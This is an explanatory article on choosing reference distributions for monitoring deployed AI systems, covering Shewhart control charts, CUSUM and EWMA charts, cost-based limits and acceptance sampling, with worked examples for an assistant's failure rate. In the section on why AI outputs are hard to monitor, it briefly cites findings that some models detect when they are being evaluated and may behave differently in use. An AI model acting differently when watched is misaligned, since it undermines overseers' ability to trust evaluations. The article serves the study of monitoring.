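# Choosing reference distributions for monitoring deployed AI systems

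## What a reference distribution does in monitoring

Organisations that deploy an AI system usually want to know whether it still behaves as it did when they approved it. To check, a monitor regularly samples the system's outputs, scores each one, and summarises the scores as a single number, such as the share of failures. It then compares that number with the reference distribution, which describes the values the number takes when nothing is wrong. If the number is too far from the values expected under the reference distribution, the monitor raises an alarm and someone has to investigate.

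The reference has to be a distribution because a healthy system's results vary from day to day. Suppose a company randomly samples 400 of its deployed assistant's responses each day, and a grader marks each one as acceptable or failed. When nothing is wrong, the true failure rate is 4%, so the sample contains 16 failures on average. The company fears that a change, such as a bad update to the underlying model, will double the rate to 8%, or an average of 32 failures a day.

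The reference distribution here gives the probability of each possible number of failures on a normal day, from 0 to 400. If one failure doesn't make another more likely, even the most common count, 16, occurs on only about one normal day in ten. A count of 19 is therefore very weak evidence of a problem, but a count of 32 should concern the company. The company uses the distribution to set a control limit between these two counts, and the monitor raises an alarm when a day's count exceeds that limit.

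The company never observes the 4% directly, so it has to estimate that figure from a batch of graded responses, called the reference sample. The estimate may be wrong. A reference is misspecified if it differs from how the system behaves when nothing is wrong.

### False alarms and missed deviations

Quality engineers say that a process is "in control" when it varies only in its usual way. An alarm raised in that state is a false alarm. A missed deviation occurs when the system has changed but the monitor raises no alarm, or raises one too late to be useful.

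Engineers often measure both errors by the average run length, the mean number of checks until an alarm. NCSS's *X bar and R Charts*, the documentation of a statistics package, describes it as the typical way to express how often false positives occur. The run length should be long while the process is in control and short after a change. With one check a day, an in-control average run length of 200 means a false alarm about every 200 days. If the average run length is 2 after the failure rate doubles, the company finds out on the second day, on average.

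For a given reference and sample size, moving the control limit improves one of these figures and worsens the other. A stricter limit catches the doubling sooner but makes staff investigate more ordinary bad days. A wrong reference causes separate problems. If the company believes that its assistant normally fails 3% of the time, ordinary days at 4% will look slightly bad and alarms will come too often. If it believes the normal rate is 6%, a real rise to 8% will look like a small fluctuation and the monitor will raise no alarm, which staff could easily mistake for a sign that the assistant is working normally.

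### Usual variation and assignable causes

The idea that only some variation deserves an investigation goes back to Walter Shewhart, who worked on the quality of telephone equipment at Bell Telephone Laboratories. In *Economic Control of Quality of Manufactured Product* (1931), Shewhart asked his readers to write the letter "a" repeatedly and try to make every copy alike. Nobody can, because the paper is a little rough, the pencil lead is uneven, and there are surely other causes that nobody could list. Yet one person's letters vary within a range of their own, and a reader can tell them from somebody else's. Shewhart therefore defined a phenomenon as controlled when past experience lets us predict, at least within limits, how it will vary in future.

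Shewhart called any unknown cause of variation a chance cause. When a fixed set of chance causes is at work, the probability of each result stays constant over time, and there is nothing to gain from asking why Tuesday was worse than Monday. He called causes outside that set assignable causes. A worn tool or a bad delivery of raw material would be an example. He postulated, with support from experience at Bell, that people can find and remove assignable causes.

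His first illustration is close to the assistant's case. Inspectors checked an average of 483 pieces of one type of apparatus each month for a year, and on average 1.1% were defective. The figure was 3.0% in May and 2.8% in October. Both months fell outside the limits that Shewhart derived from past experience, so he would look for an assignable cause. The same percentage can be unremarkable against a different reference. A second type of apparatus also had a month at 3.0%, but he would have left that variation to chance, because the inspectors had checked only 99 pieces that month and three defects are not surprising in so small a sample.

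Shewhart said bluntly that theory alone could not set the limits. In his view, they were justified only if people who investigated the points outside them found causes. As evidence, he reported that Bell's engineers had tracked down the causes of monthly figures that fell outside the limits for about thirty items of telephone equipment. Between 1923–24 and the latter part of 1926, the share of results in control rose from 68% to 84%, and the average defect rate fell from 1.4% to 0.8%. There was no comparison group, so some of that improvement might have happened anyway. Shewhart called the evidence one-sided because it did not show whether points inside the limits also had causes worth finding.

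For that he turned to an experiment on a new insulating material. Engineers took 204 measurements of electrical resistance and averaged them in groups of four. Several averages fell outside the limits. The engineers found several causes and removed them, and in a new series every point fell inside. They then searched hard for more causes and found none. This is a single case, but it tests both whether points outside the limits have causes that can be found and whether further searching is fruitless once every point falls inside.

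### Establishing the reference, then monitoring against it

Process control has two phases. In Phase I, an organisation analyses past data to learn what normal looks like and to check that the process was in control when it collected the data. In Phase II, which *Shewhart Control Charts in Phase I* describes as real-time monitoring, it compares each new result with the Phase I reference. In its practice for control charts, the standards body ASTM similarly describes using historical data first to assess the process and calculate limits for later use, then using the chart as a monitor once the special (or assignable) causes are gone. SAS's *Characteristics of Shewhart Charts* draws a related distinction between limits that an analyst estimates from the data at hand, often while still bringing the process under control, and standard limits set beforehand.

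Phase I is circular, because the company needs a reference to tell which past days were abnormal, but needs to leave out the abnormal days to get a good reference. The usual solution is to repeat the calculation. A teaching sheet from Ontario Tech University recommends computing limits from all the data, investigating the points that fall outside, removing the samples concerned, and computing the limits again. In Shewhart's apparatus example, if his engineers had traced the results for May and October to causes they could fix, dropping those two months would have lowered the average defect rate from 1.09% to 0.72%, and later results would have been compared with a noticeably stricter reference.

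For the assistant, Phase I might cover a month of grades, or 12,000 responses at 400 a day. If the assistant's search tool was down on one of those days and failures jumped, that day should be removed, because someone knows the cause and doesn't consider it normal. A bad day with no cause that anyone can find should probably stay, because removing every bad day would make the reference understate the system's normal variation.

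A process may have changed even when every point lies within the control limits. *Introduction to Control Charts* gives the example of thirty points within the limits, where the first 25 are above the centre line and the last five are below it. That order isn't random, so something has presumably changed. If a company treated such a month as one stable period, its reference would describe neither the earlier behaviour nor the later.

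### Normal, required and close enough

People who set up monitors often run together three things that need separate decisions. The reference is what the system normally does. The specification is what it ought to do. The tolerance is how far from the reference a result may stray before a test counts the difference as a deviation. (Engineers also use "tolerance" for the permitted range of a part's dimensions, which is closer to a specification.)

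Suppose the company has promised its customers that no more than 2% of responses will fail, but the assistant steadily fails 4% of the time. The assistant is in control, so a monitor with a correct reference will raise only the occasional false alarm. Monitoring for change won't reveal that the failure rate is twice the promised limit, because the rate isn't changing. The company needs to compare the 4% with its promise and then improve the assistant. If it instead uses the promised 2% as the monitor's reference, alarms will be constant and won't indicate whether anything changed the day before.

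A system can also change for the better. Suppose a new model lowers the failure rate to 1%, and the daily counts fall well below what the reference predicts. The drop is worth investigating, because a grader that had stopped detecting failures would produce the same low counts. If the improvement is real, the company should establish a new reference. Otherwise, the failure rate could later rise from 1% back to 4% without the monitor flagging it.

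Tolerance becomes important as samples grow. With 400 graded responses a day, the company can't reliably detect a move from 4.0% to 4.2% in a single day's figures. With 400,000, it would almost certainly detect it. Whether a change that small warrants a response depends on harm and cost, which the sample doesn't measure. Without a tolerance, the company would respond to any change its sample is large enough to detect.

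In *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, a review of 94 academic and industry sources, Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026) similarly treat defining a baseline (a common name for the reference) and configuring thresholds as separate steps, because the same computed figure can lead to different conclusions under different baselines and thresholds. They also point out that detecting a shift establishes neither its cause nor its consequences, so a difference from the reference does not by itself show that anything has got worse.

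### Why AI outputs make the choice hard

Shewhart began from the postulate that not all systems of chance causes let us predict the future from the past. He would bet on the proportion of heads in a hundred tosses of a penny thirty years ahead, but not on the price of a stock. A reference distribution is only worth having for things that behave more like the penny, and it isn't obvious that a deployed AI system does. A fixed model that answers a steady stream of similar questions may come close. An assistant is more like the stock if its supplier updates the model every few weeks and its users keep finding new uses for it.

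Monitoring is difficult partly because the same prompt can produce different answers. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) note in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* that the differences under identical conditions can be subtle or vast. Variation in a telephone part is a departure from the design, but two differently worded answers from an assistant may both be good, so comparing today's answer with a stored one isn't enough. The company has to score the answers on something it cares about and compare enough scores to tell a change from ordinary variation.

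The requests change too, and the company has little control over what people ask its assistant, whereas a manufacturer can insist on the same grade of steel. The prompt mix, meaning the proportions of different kinds of request, may shift with the season or after a new group of customers signs up. If harder questions become more common, the failure rate rises even though the model hasn't changed. Testing before release doesn't solve this, because the testers have to guess the mix. Test results may also be a poor reference because Rao and colleagues cite findings that some models can detect when someone is evaluating them, which raises the suspicion that those models behave differently in use.

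Somebody also has to decide what counts as a failure. Rao and colleagues cite Dolin and co-authors' point that correct labels for deployed systems are often late, costly or unavailable. Grading 400 responses a day comes to 146,000 a year, and many organisations will want another language model to do it. The measured failure rate then depends on both models, so an update to the grader can change it even if the assistant stays the same.

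There doesn't seem to be an agreed way of choosing a reference under these conditions, though one would help. A report by Rao and colleagues, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4, lists "Establishing performance baselines and thresholds" as a gap, its term for a matter that is under-explored or gets too little attention. The report draws on three workshops in April and May 2025 and a review of 87 papers, but the evidence for this gap is much thinner, as the passage cites no paper and relies on remarks by workshop participants. They asked what assumptions monitoring should start from and whether anyone had established baselines, and they wanted "deviation thresholds" that would trigger a review or a correction. The organisers worked from notes and chat logs rather than recordings, and they do not report how many participants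 raised the point.

So the report is decent evidence that practitioners feel the lack of guidance, but weak evidence of how large the lack is. The review by Naveed and colleagues suggests that there is no shortage of tools. Of its 94 sources, 78 present a monitoring approach or tool, but 45 of those offer no formal evaluation, and only nine evaluate monitoring in live production. A company can easily buy software that compares its system's outputs with a baseline, but it will have much more trouble finding out whether the baseline was a good one.

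Rao and colleagues also suggest that people working on AI monitoring may be overlooking useful methods from other kinds of monitoring. This seems likely for the choice of a reference, since manufacturers have been setting limits from past experience, and dealing with the consequences of bad ones, since the 1920s.

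## How the reference sets alarm limits on control charts

A control chart plots the result of each check in time order. It has a centre line at the value expected under the reference, and a control limit on one or both sides. On the charts that Shewhart introduced, a point raises an alarm if it lies beyond a limit, regardless of earlier results. Engineers usually place the limits three standard deviations from the centre and call them three-sigma limits.

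### The three-sigma limit for a failure rate

For a failure rate, the limit follows from the reference rate and the sample size alone. Score each failed response as 1 and each acceptable one as 0. If a response fails with probability $p$, its score has mean $p$ and variance $p(1-p)$. When responses fail independently of each other their variances add up, so the number of failures among $n$ responses has mean $np$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{np(1-p)}$. With a reference rate of $p_0$, the upper control limit is

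$$np_0 + 3\sqrt{np_0(1-p_0)}$$

For 400 responses and a reference failure rate of 4%, the mean is 16 failures, the standard deviation is 3.9 and the limit is 27.8, so the assistant's monitor raises an alarm at 28 or more failures. Dividing the limit by the number of responses, $n$, gives a failure rate limit of 6.9%, which is the form used in University of Minnesota Morris' *P Chart*.

The reference rate determines both the centre and the spread in the formula, and small errors in it can reverse the conclusion. In a worked example by NIST, engineers test a new method of making wafers against a reference defect rate of 10%. In a sample of 200 wafers, 13% are defective, which is 1.41 standard deviations above the reference. The test requires 1.645, so the engineers can't conclude that the new method is worse. With a reference of 9%, the same sample would have been 1.98 standard deviations above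 it, and they would have concluded that the new method was worse.

Setting limits at three standard deviations is a convention. If results follow a normal distribution, 0.27% of them fall outside the two limits and 0.135% fall above the upper one, so a chart with only an upper limit should give a false alarm about once in 741 checks. The assistant's chart gives false alarms more often than that, even with the correct reference rate. Under the exact binomial distribution, the probability of 28 or more failures is 0.34%, or about once in 294 days. Counts of rare failures have a longer upper tail than a normal distribution, and the three-sigma formula does not adjust for it.

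The company can avoid this by setting the limit from the exact distribution. SAS's *PCHART Statement* offers this option as "probability limits", for which the user specifies an acceptable probability of a false alarm. Because counts are whole numbers, the company can't match every chosen probability exactly. An alarm set at 29 failures would go off falsely every 570 days, and one set at 30 would do so about every 1,140 days.

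### Three references for one assistant

Suppose the assistant's true normal failure rate is 4%, but the company may have settled on 3% or 6%, perhaps because its reference sample was unrepresentative. The limits in the table come from applying the three-sigma formula to each reference, and the resulting probabilities are calculated from the exact binomial distribution. The third column gives the false alarm rate that the company would calculate if it trusted its reference.

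| Reference | Alarm at | False alarms expected | False alarms at the true 4% | Days at 8% that raise an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 23 failures | one in 383 days | one in 18 days | 96.5% |
| 4% | 28 failures | one in 294 days | one in 294 days | 79.4% |
| 6% | 39 failures | one in 456 days | one in 2.4 million days | 11.7% |

All three charts are labelled "three-sigma", and their expected false alarm rates are similar. But the 3% reference puts the limit 1.6 true standard deviations from the true mean, and the 6% reference puts it 5.7 away. A wrong reference therefore changes the threshold without the company knowing. These two charts behave almost exactly as if the company had used the correct reference and chosen a multiple of 1.6 or 5.7 instead of three.

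The 3% reference catches nearly every day at 8%, but it also raises about 20 false alarms a year. If a real doubling happens once a year, roughly one alarm in 21 is real, and I would expect staff to stop taking the alarms seriously long before the real one arrives. Someone who reviewed only the incidents that the monitor caught would overlook the false alarms and might well call this reference the best of the three.

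With the 6% reference, the chart takes 8.5 days on average to signal the doubled failure rate, compared with 1.3 days with the correct 4% reference. A lower limit would help to expose the wrong reference. With the 6% reference, that limit is 9.75 failures a day, and the assistant has 9 or fewer on about one day in 25 at its normal 4% rate. The company would soon investigate an improvement that hadn't happened, and might then check the reference.

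### Measures on a continuous scale

Many monitored quantities are averages, such as a mean quality score, and often follow a normal distribution closely enough. The reference for such a quantity has a centre and a spread, and a company can get either one wrong independently of the other.

With limits on both sides and a correct reference, the in-control average run length is 1/0.0027, or about 370 checks. If the centre line is $e$ standard deviations away from the true mean, one limit is that much closer and the other that much further away. The probability of an alarm at each check becomes

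$$\Phi(-3+e) + \Phi(-3-e)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. The average run length is 1 divided by this probability.

Software makers and textbooks publish tables of run lengths to show how fast a chart detects a shift when its centre is correct. JMP's *Using ARL (Average Run Length) to determine the performance of a control chart*, for example, lists an average of 281 checks for a shift of 0.25 standard deviations and 155 for a shift of 0.5. A shift of one standard deviation takes about 44. The formula depends only on the distance between the process and the centre line, so the same figures are also the in-control run lengths when the centre is misplaced by those amounts. An error of half a standard deviation more than doubles the rate of false alarms, and an error of one standard deviation multiplies it by more than eight.

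A centre set too high delays the detection of a rise in the mean and speeds up the detection of a fall. A centre set too low does the opposite, so the harm depends on which change the company is worried about. Suppose the mean rises by one standard deviation. With a correct centre, an alarm takes about 44 checks on average. If the centre is half a standard deviation too high, the rise looks half as large and the alarm takes 155 checks. If the centre is half a standard deviation too low, the alarm takes only about 15.

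Errors in the spread are about as harmful as errors in the centre. Suppose the company underestimates the standard deviation by 10%. Its limits then lie 2.7 true standard deviations from the centre, and the in-control average run length drops from 370 to about 144. If it overestimates by 10%, the limits lie at 3.3 and the run length rises to about 1,030. Catching a shift of one standard deviation takes about 22 checks in the first case and 93 in the second.

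The shape of the distribution matters as well, because the false alarm rate with three-sigma limits depends on how much probability lies in the far tails. Student's t distribution with five degrees of freedom looks much like a normal curve in the middle but produces more extreme values. If it is rescaled to match the reference's mean and standard deviation, 1.2% of results fall outside the limits, and the in-control average run length is 85. A company that assumed a normal distribution would therefore get more than four times the false alarms it planned for, even if it estimated the centre and spread perfectly. Averaging many scores brings the distribution closer to normal, so the problem is greatest for single measurements and for averages that a few extreme responses dominate.

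These figures are averages, and individual runs vary widely. SigmaXL's *Average Run Length (ARL)* describes the 370 as the mean of a geometric distribution. Half of all runs on a correct chart end within 257 checks, and nearly a quarter end within 100. An early false alarm is therefore poor evidence that the reference is wrong.

With 400 graded responses a day, the standard deviation of the assistant's daily failure rate is about one percentage point, so an error of 0.25 standard deviations means setting the reference at 3.75% when the true rate is 4%. An error of that size has little effect on a three-sigma chart. If the company grades 4,000 responses a day to make the monitor more sensitive, the standard deviation shrinks to about 0.3 points. The same quarter-point error is then about 0.8 standard deviations, enough to cut an in-control run length of 370 to well under 100. Larger samples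 therefore need a more accurate reference or an explicit tolerance.

### Charts that accumulate evidence

The Shewhart chart works well for the doubling that the company fears, since a move from 16 to 32 failures is about four standard deviations. It detects smaller changes slowly. If the failure rate rises from 4% to 5%, a day has 28 or more failures only 4.8% of the time, so the company waits three weeks on average for an alarm. Many days in those weeks are slightly worse than usual, but the chart doesn't use them. Bourazas, in lecture slides on process control, describes this as throwing away useful information in the recent history.

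The statistician E. S. Page proposed a remedy in 1954, the cumulative sum or CUSUM chart. The monitor first expresses each result $x_i$ as a distance from the reference mean $\mu_0$ in units of the reference standard deviation $\sigma_0$, so that $y_i = (x_i - \mu_0)/\sigma_0$. It then subtracts an allowance $k$ and adds the remainder to a running total, which it resets to zero whenever it would become negative:

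$$C_i = \max(0,\; C_{i-1} + y_i - k)$$

The chart raises an alarm when the total exceeds a limit $h$. To detect falls as well as rises, the monitor keeps a second total for results below the mean. The allowance $k$ is usually half the size of the shift that the company wants to detect quickly. Ordinary results then average $k$ below the allowance, so the total keeps returning to zero. After a shift of that size, they average $k$ above it, so the total climbs.

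*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a chapter of an open textbook, gives an example with a reference mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 5. The first seven results come from that distribution, and the next eight from one with a mean of about 56.5. None of the 15 results crosses the three-sigma limits of 35 and 65. The chapter uses $k = 0.5$ and $h = 5$ for the CUSUM. After seven results the CUSUM total is 0.14. The eighth result is 59.8, or 1.95 standard deviations above the reference mean, so the total becomes 0.14 + 1.95 − 0.5 = 1.59. It then rises to 2.99, 4.35 and 4.98, and passes 5 at the twelfth result, the fifth after the change.

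On average, this CUSUM takes about 10 checks to detect a shift of one standard deviation, compared with 44 for the three-sigma chart, and its in-control average run length is also longer, at 465 checks. The three-sigma chart is faster for large shifts, above about 2.5 standard deviations according to JMP, so some engineers run both charts. Starting both CUSUM totals at $h/2$ instead of zero speeds up detection just after a restart, for instance when the company has rolled back a bad update and wants to be sure that the repair worked. This cuts the average detection time from 10.4 checks to 6.35 and shortens the in-control run length only slightly, from 465 to 430.

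The exponentially weighted moving average, or EWMA, is a close relative that Roberts introduced in 1959, according to Montana State University's *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Charts*. The monitor updates a running average with each result:

$$z_i = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda) z_{i-1}$$

An EWMA chart starts its weighted average at the reference mean and raises an alarm when the average moves too far from that mean. The weight on the latest result, $\lambda$, lies between 0 and 1. A large $\lambda$ makes the chart behave like Shewhart's because the latest result dominates the average, while a small one gives earlier results more influence and makes the chart behave like a CUSUM. With $\lambda = 0.2$ and limits chosen to give the same in-control run length of 465, the EWMA also takes about 10 checks to detect a shift of one standard deviation.

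### Why accumulation makes a wrong reference worse

An error in the centre affects each check on a Shewhart chart separately, but a CUSUM adds the error to a running total at every check and carries it forward to later ones.

Page's procedure has a more general form in which the monitor compares two descriptions of the data: the reference $f_0$ and the feared state $f_1$. Each result $x$ adds $\ln[f_1(x)/f_0(x)]$ to the total, a positive amount if the result is more probable in the feared state and a negative amount if it is more probable under the reference. Now let $g$ be the distribution that the results really follow when nothing is wrong. The mean step is

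$$E_g\!\left[\ln\frac{f_1(x)}{f_0(x)}\right] = E_g\!\left[\ln\frac{g(x)}{f_0(x)}\right] - E_g\!\left[\ln\frac{g(x)}{f_1(x)}\right] = D(g,f_0) - D(g,f_1)$$

where $E_g$ is the average over results drawn from $g$. The quantity $D$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. It is zero when the two are identical, and larger when data from the first are easier to tell apart from data from the second.

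If the reference is correct, $g$ equals $f_0$, the first term is zero, and the mean step is negative, so the total keeps falling back to zero. If the reference is wrong, the first term is positive and raises the mean step. Once the system's normal behaviour is further from the reference than from the feared state, the mean step is positive and the chart climbs towards an alarm even though nothing has changed. Raising the limit $h$ delays this alarm but cannot prevent it.

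Suppose the distributions are normal with the same spread, and that, in standard deviations, the reference mean is 0, the feared mean is $\delta$ and the true mean in ordinary operation is $e$. The true distribution's divergences from the reference and feared distributions are then $e^2/2$ and $(\delta-e)^2/2$, and the mean step is their difference, $\delta(e - \delta/2)$. Apart from the factor $\delta$, this is the ordinary CUSUM with $k = \delta/2$. With $k = 0.5$, setting the reference mean 0.25 standard deviations too low halves the average downward step in the total, and setting it 0.5 too low removes it.

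Published run lengths support this. The table compares the figures SAS gives for a two-sided CUSUM with $k = 0.5$ and $h = 5$ with those for a three-sigma chart. As before, the published shifts represent errors in the centre.

| Error in the centre (standard deviations) | In-control run length, three-sigma chart | In-control run length, CUSUM | Mean step of the CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 370 | 465 | −0.5 |
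| 0.25 | 281 | 139 | −0.25 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 | 0 |
| 1 | 44 | 10 | +0.5 |

An error of 0.25 standard deviations in the reference shortens the Shewhart chart's run length by about a quarter and the CUSUM's by 70%. At 0.5, the CUSUM gives a false alarm every 38 checks, four times as often as the Shewhart chart. The EWMA with $\lambda = 0.2$ does no better, with a run length of about 40. The charts are working as designed, because they are good at detecting small, persistent differences from the reference, and a small error in the reference creates such a difference.

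Raising $h$ does little to reduce false alarms when the reference's centre is wrong. In the same SAS table, going from $h = 5$ to $h = 6$ lengthens the in-control run from 465 to 1,277 checks if the reference is correct, but only from 38 to 51 if the centre is off by half a standard deviation. With a correct reference, the total has a downward pull, so a false alarm needs an unusual streak of results, and a slightly higher limit makes that streak much rarer. Without the pull, ordinary variation soon takes the total past either value of $h$.

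Raising the allowance $k$ works better. A CUSUM with $k = 1$ and $h = 2.5$ has an in-control run length of 358, which falls to 191 if the centre is off by 0.25 standard deviations and to 68 if it is off by 0.5. The larger allowance in effect makes the chart more tolerant of small errors in the reference. This design takes 13.4 checks to detect a shift of one standard deviation, about three more than the standard design, but is slightly faster for shifts of two. Lowering $k$ to 0.25, with $h = 8$, gives a similar run length of 368 when the centre is correct but only 84 when it is off by 0.25. For a company unsure of its reference, slightly slower detection of small shifts seems a good tradeoff.

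The same reasoning applies to the assistant's counts. (The international standard, ISO's *Control charts* (2021), covers CUSUM charts for counts as well as measurements.) With a reference of 4% and a feared rate of 8%, the general formula means adding each day's failures to a running total and subtracting an allowance of 23.1. The assistant normally has 16 failures a day, so the total has a strong downward drift. With a reference of 3% and a feared doubling to 6%, the allowance is 17.3. The company thinks the total drifts down by 5.3 failures a day, but because the assistant actually has 16 failures a day, the drift is only 1.3.

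If the company wants to catch a smaller rise, from its supposed 3% to 5%, the allowance drops to 15.7. The true average of 16 is above that, so the total climbs by about a third of a failure a day even when nothing is wrong. This happens even though the true rate of 4% is halfway between 3% and 5%, because variation in a count grows with the failure rate. That makes 400 responses at 4% a little easier to distinguish from 3%, with a divergence of 0.62 a day, than from 5%, with a divergence of 0.45.

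A reference that is too high can make the CUSUM useless in the opposite way, by causing it to miss a real increase in failures. Suppose the company believes that 6% is normal and designs the chart to detect a doubling to 12%. The allowance is then 34.8 failures a day. If the true rate doubles from 4% to 8%, the assistant has 32 failures a day, which is still below the allowance, so the total drifts down. A chance run of bad days may eventually cause an alarm, but the total doesn't build up gradually as the method requires.

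### Choosing the limit by cost

In his 1954 paper, Page treated the two average run lengths as costs. The average run length shows how much will be spent on false alarms when output is satisfactory, and how long poor output will continue, and so how much scrap the factory will produce, when it is not. Choosing the limit then means minimising the total cost. SAS calls this economic design and says that it typically requires numerical optimisation for a CUSUM. For a single limit on a Shewhart chart, the calculation is short.

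Suppose that each false alarm costs the company 1,000 dollars in staff time, that each day at the doubled failure rate costs 10,000 dollars in harm to customers, and that a doubling happens once a year. (The figures are invented, and the company would have to supply its own.) The yearly cost is then

- the number of false alarms a year times 1,000 dollars, plus
- the average number of days until a doubling raises an alarm times 10,000 dollars.

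The table uses the correct rates of 4% and 8%.

| Alarm at | False alarms a year | Days until a doubling raises an alarm | Yearly cost in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 failures | 19.9 | 1.04 | 30,200 |
| 26 failures | 4.2 | 1.13 | 15,500 |
| 28 failures | 1.2 | 1.26 | 13,800 |
| 30 failures | 0.3 | 1.49 | 15,200 |
| 39 failures | almost none | 8.53 | 85,300 |

With these figures, the cheapest limit is 28, which happens to match the three-sigma limit. It stays cheapest if a day of doubled failures costs between about 6 and 14 times as much as an investigation. If doublings came once in ten years, the best limit would be 30. In lecture notes on quality control, Maghsoodloo explains that false alarms are very expensive and disruptive in manufacturing because the operator must stop the process whenever a point falls outside the limits. An alarm about the assistant may only require someone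 to read thirty transcripts, in which case a company that copies the three-sigma convention probably misses more deviations than it needs to.

The first and last rows show the limits the company would get from references of 3% and 6%. At these costs, the 6% reference is a much worse mistake than the 3% one. The 3% reference becomes the worse mistake if a day at the doubled rate costs less than about 2.7 investigations, so whether a company should prefer to err too low or too high depends on its costs.

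The calculation itself needs a reference, because the number of false alarms depends on the normal failure rate. If the company believes that this rate is 3% and still fears 8%, it will choose 24 failures as the cheapest limit and expect to pay about 11,000 dollars a year, but it will actually pay about 22,900. If it believes the normal rate is 6%, it will choose 34 failures and pay about 26,200. Both costs are lower than those of three-sigma limits based on the same wrong references, because the calculation takes the feared rate of 8% into account. They are still far above the 13,800 dollars the company would pay with the correct reference.

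## How the reference decides which batches pass acceptance sampling

A control chart follows a process as it runs, but some decisions concern a fixed batch. Suppose the company also has a language model write 10,000 summaries of old support cases, and must decide whether to add them to its help system. Reading them all would take months. In acceptance sampling, the company grades $n$ randomly chosen summaries and accepts the whole batch if at most $c$ fail.

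H. F. Dodge and H. G. Romig worked out the theory at Bell in the same years that Shewhart developed his control charts. In *A Method of Sampling Inspection*, Dodge and Romig (1929) used probability theory to protect the buyer from bad batches at the lowest inspection cost. In *Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables*, Dodge and Romig (1941) date the first of their concepts to 1924 and provide tables where an inspector can look up $n$ and $c$.

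### Two quality levels and a curve

The company starts by choosing two failure rates. The plan should nearly always accept a batch at the lower rate, called the acceptable quality level, and nearly always reject one at the higher rate, called the rejectable quality level. The producer's risk is the probability of rejecting a batch at the acceptable level, and the consumer's risk is the probability of accepting one at the rejectable level.

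Suppose the company chooses 1% and 5% as its quality levels, and wants a producer's risk of at most 5% and a consumer's risk of at most 10%. A sample of 134 summaries with at most 3 failures meets these requirements. If a fraction $p$ of the batch is bad, the probability of accepting it is

$$P_a(p) = \sum_{d=0}^{c} \binom{n}{d} p^d (1-p)^{n-d}$$

Plotting this probability against $p$ gives the operating characteristic curve. These are some points on the curve for the company's plan:

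| True failure rate of the batch | Probability of acceptance |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 99.5% |
| 1% | 95.4% |
| 2% | 71.9% |
| 3% | 42.7% |
| 4% | 21.2% |
| 5% | 9.3% |
| 8% | 0.5% |

The formula uses the binomial distribution, which treats every draw as independent. The company never draws the same summary twice, so the hypergeometric distribution is exact, but using it here changes the acceptance probabilities at 1% and 5% by at most about 0.2 percentage points. The difference grows when the sample is a large part of the batch. Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024), in *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation*, recommend the exact formula once the sample exceeds about a tenth of the batch.

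The reference distribution here describes how many failures to expect among 134 summaries from a batch at the acceptable level. For a control chart, the company would have estimated the normal failure rate from past data. Here it decided that 1% is good enough, so past data can't show the figure to be wrong, though it may still be a poor choice. Responses from the company's assistant fail 4% of the time when nothing is wrong, so the same plan would reject nearly four in five batches of them.

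### How the levels determine the plan

Klie and colleagues describe a simple search for the smallest plan. Starting with $c = 0$, the search finds the largest sample that keeps the producer's risk within its limit and the smallest sample that keeps the consumer's risk within its limit. If the first size is below the second, no plan with that $c$ works, so the search repeats with $c$ increased by one. For levels of 1% and 5%, the two sizes are 5 and 45 with no failures allowed, 35 and 77 with one, and 82 and 105 with two. With three they are 137 and 132, so any sample size from 132 to 137 works.

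The next table gives the smallest plan for several pairs of levels, with the same limits on both risks.

| Acceptable level | Rejectable level | $n$ | $c$ | Producer's risk | Consumer's risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 132 | 3 | 4.4% | 9.9% |
| 1% | 3% | 390 | 7 | 4.5% | 10.0% |
| 1% | 10% | 52 | 2 | 1.5% | 9.7% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 105 | 2 | 1.6% | 9.9% |
| 2% | 5% | 306 | 10 | 4.7% | 9.9% |

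The sample size depends mostly on how close together the two levels are. Lowering the rejectable level from 5% to 3% triples the sample, and raising the acceptable level from 1% to 2% more than doubles it. A slightly stricter rejectable level may therefore require grading several hundred more outputs. Batch size hardly matters, because a sample of 134 summaries is almost as informative about a batch of 100,000 as about one of 10,000. Under a flat rule such as "review 10%", the company would grade 1,000 summaries from this batch but only 20 from a batch of 200.

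The company can also save work by rejecting a batch as soon as the fourth failure turns up, which takes about 50 summaries on average if the true failure rate is 8%. In sequential sampling, the company decides after each item whether to accept the batch, reject it or continue. Klie and colleagues simulated this on two public datasets whose labelling errors other researchers had already counted, with levels of 1% and 3%. For a dataset with errors in 6.4% of its sentences, a sequential plan needed 92 inspections on average, compared with 585 for a single sample. For one with a 2.0% error rate, between the two levels, it needed 462 instead of 682, and the verdicts were inconclusive.

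Dodge and Romig's tables do use an estimated reference, but only to reduce the amount of inspection. Many combinations of sample size $n$ and allowed defects $c$ give the same consumer's risk, so Dodge and Romig choose the one that requires the least inspection at the producer's normal failure rate. The total includes rejected batches, in which inspectors check every item. For a batch of 1,000 with a rejectable level of 3% and a normal rate of 0.45%, the plan with the least inspection samples 170 items and allows at most 2 defects, which requires 205 inspections per batch on average. A plan that samples 75 items and allows no defects requires 340, because it rejects 29% of ordinary batches.

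If the normal rate is really 1.5%, the 170-item plan rejects nearly half of the batches and the average number of inspections rises to about 560. The buyer's protection doesn't change, because the consumer's risk depends only on the stipulated 3%. This is an advantage over control charts, where a wrong estimate of the normal rate can hide the deterioration the chart is meant to detect.

### Zero-failure plans

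People often want to report no failures at all. With $c = 0$, a batch with failure rate $p$ passes with probability $(1-p)^n$. At a failure rate of 1%, this probability falls below 5% when $n$ reaches 299. So 299 clean outputs exclude a failure rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence, meaning that a batch that bad would produce such a sample less than one time in twenty. The required sample is roughly 3 divided by the rate, or about 3,000 clean outputs for a rate of 0.1%.

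The plan rejects many good batches. A batch with one failure per thousand summaries passes only 74% of the time. To pass 95% of the time, a batch needs a failure rate of about one in 5,800 or lower. That strictness may be right for failures that could injure someone. If the failures are only clumsy summaries, the company would often reject good batches, and staff would soon be tempted to explain away the one failure they found.

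### When the grader makes mistakes

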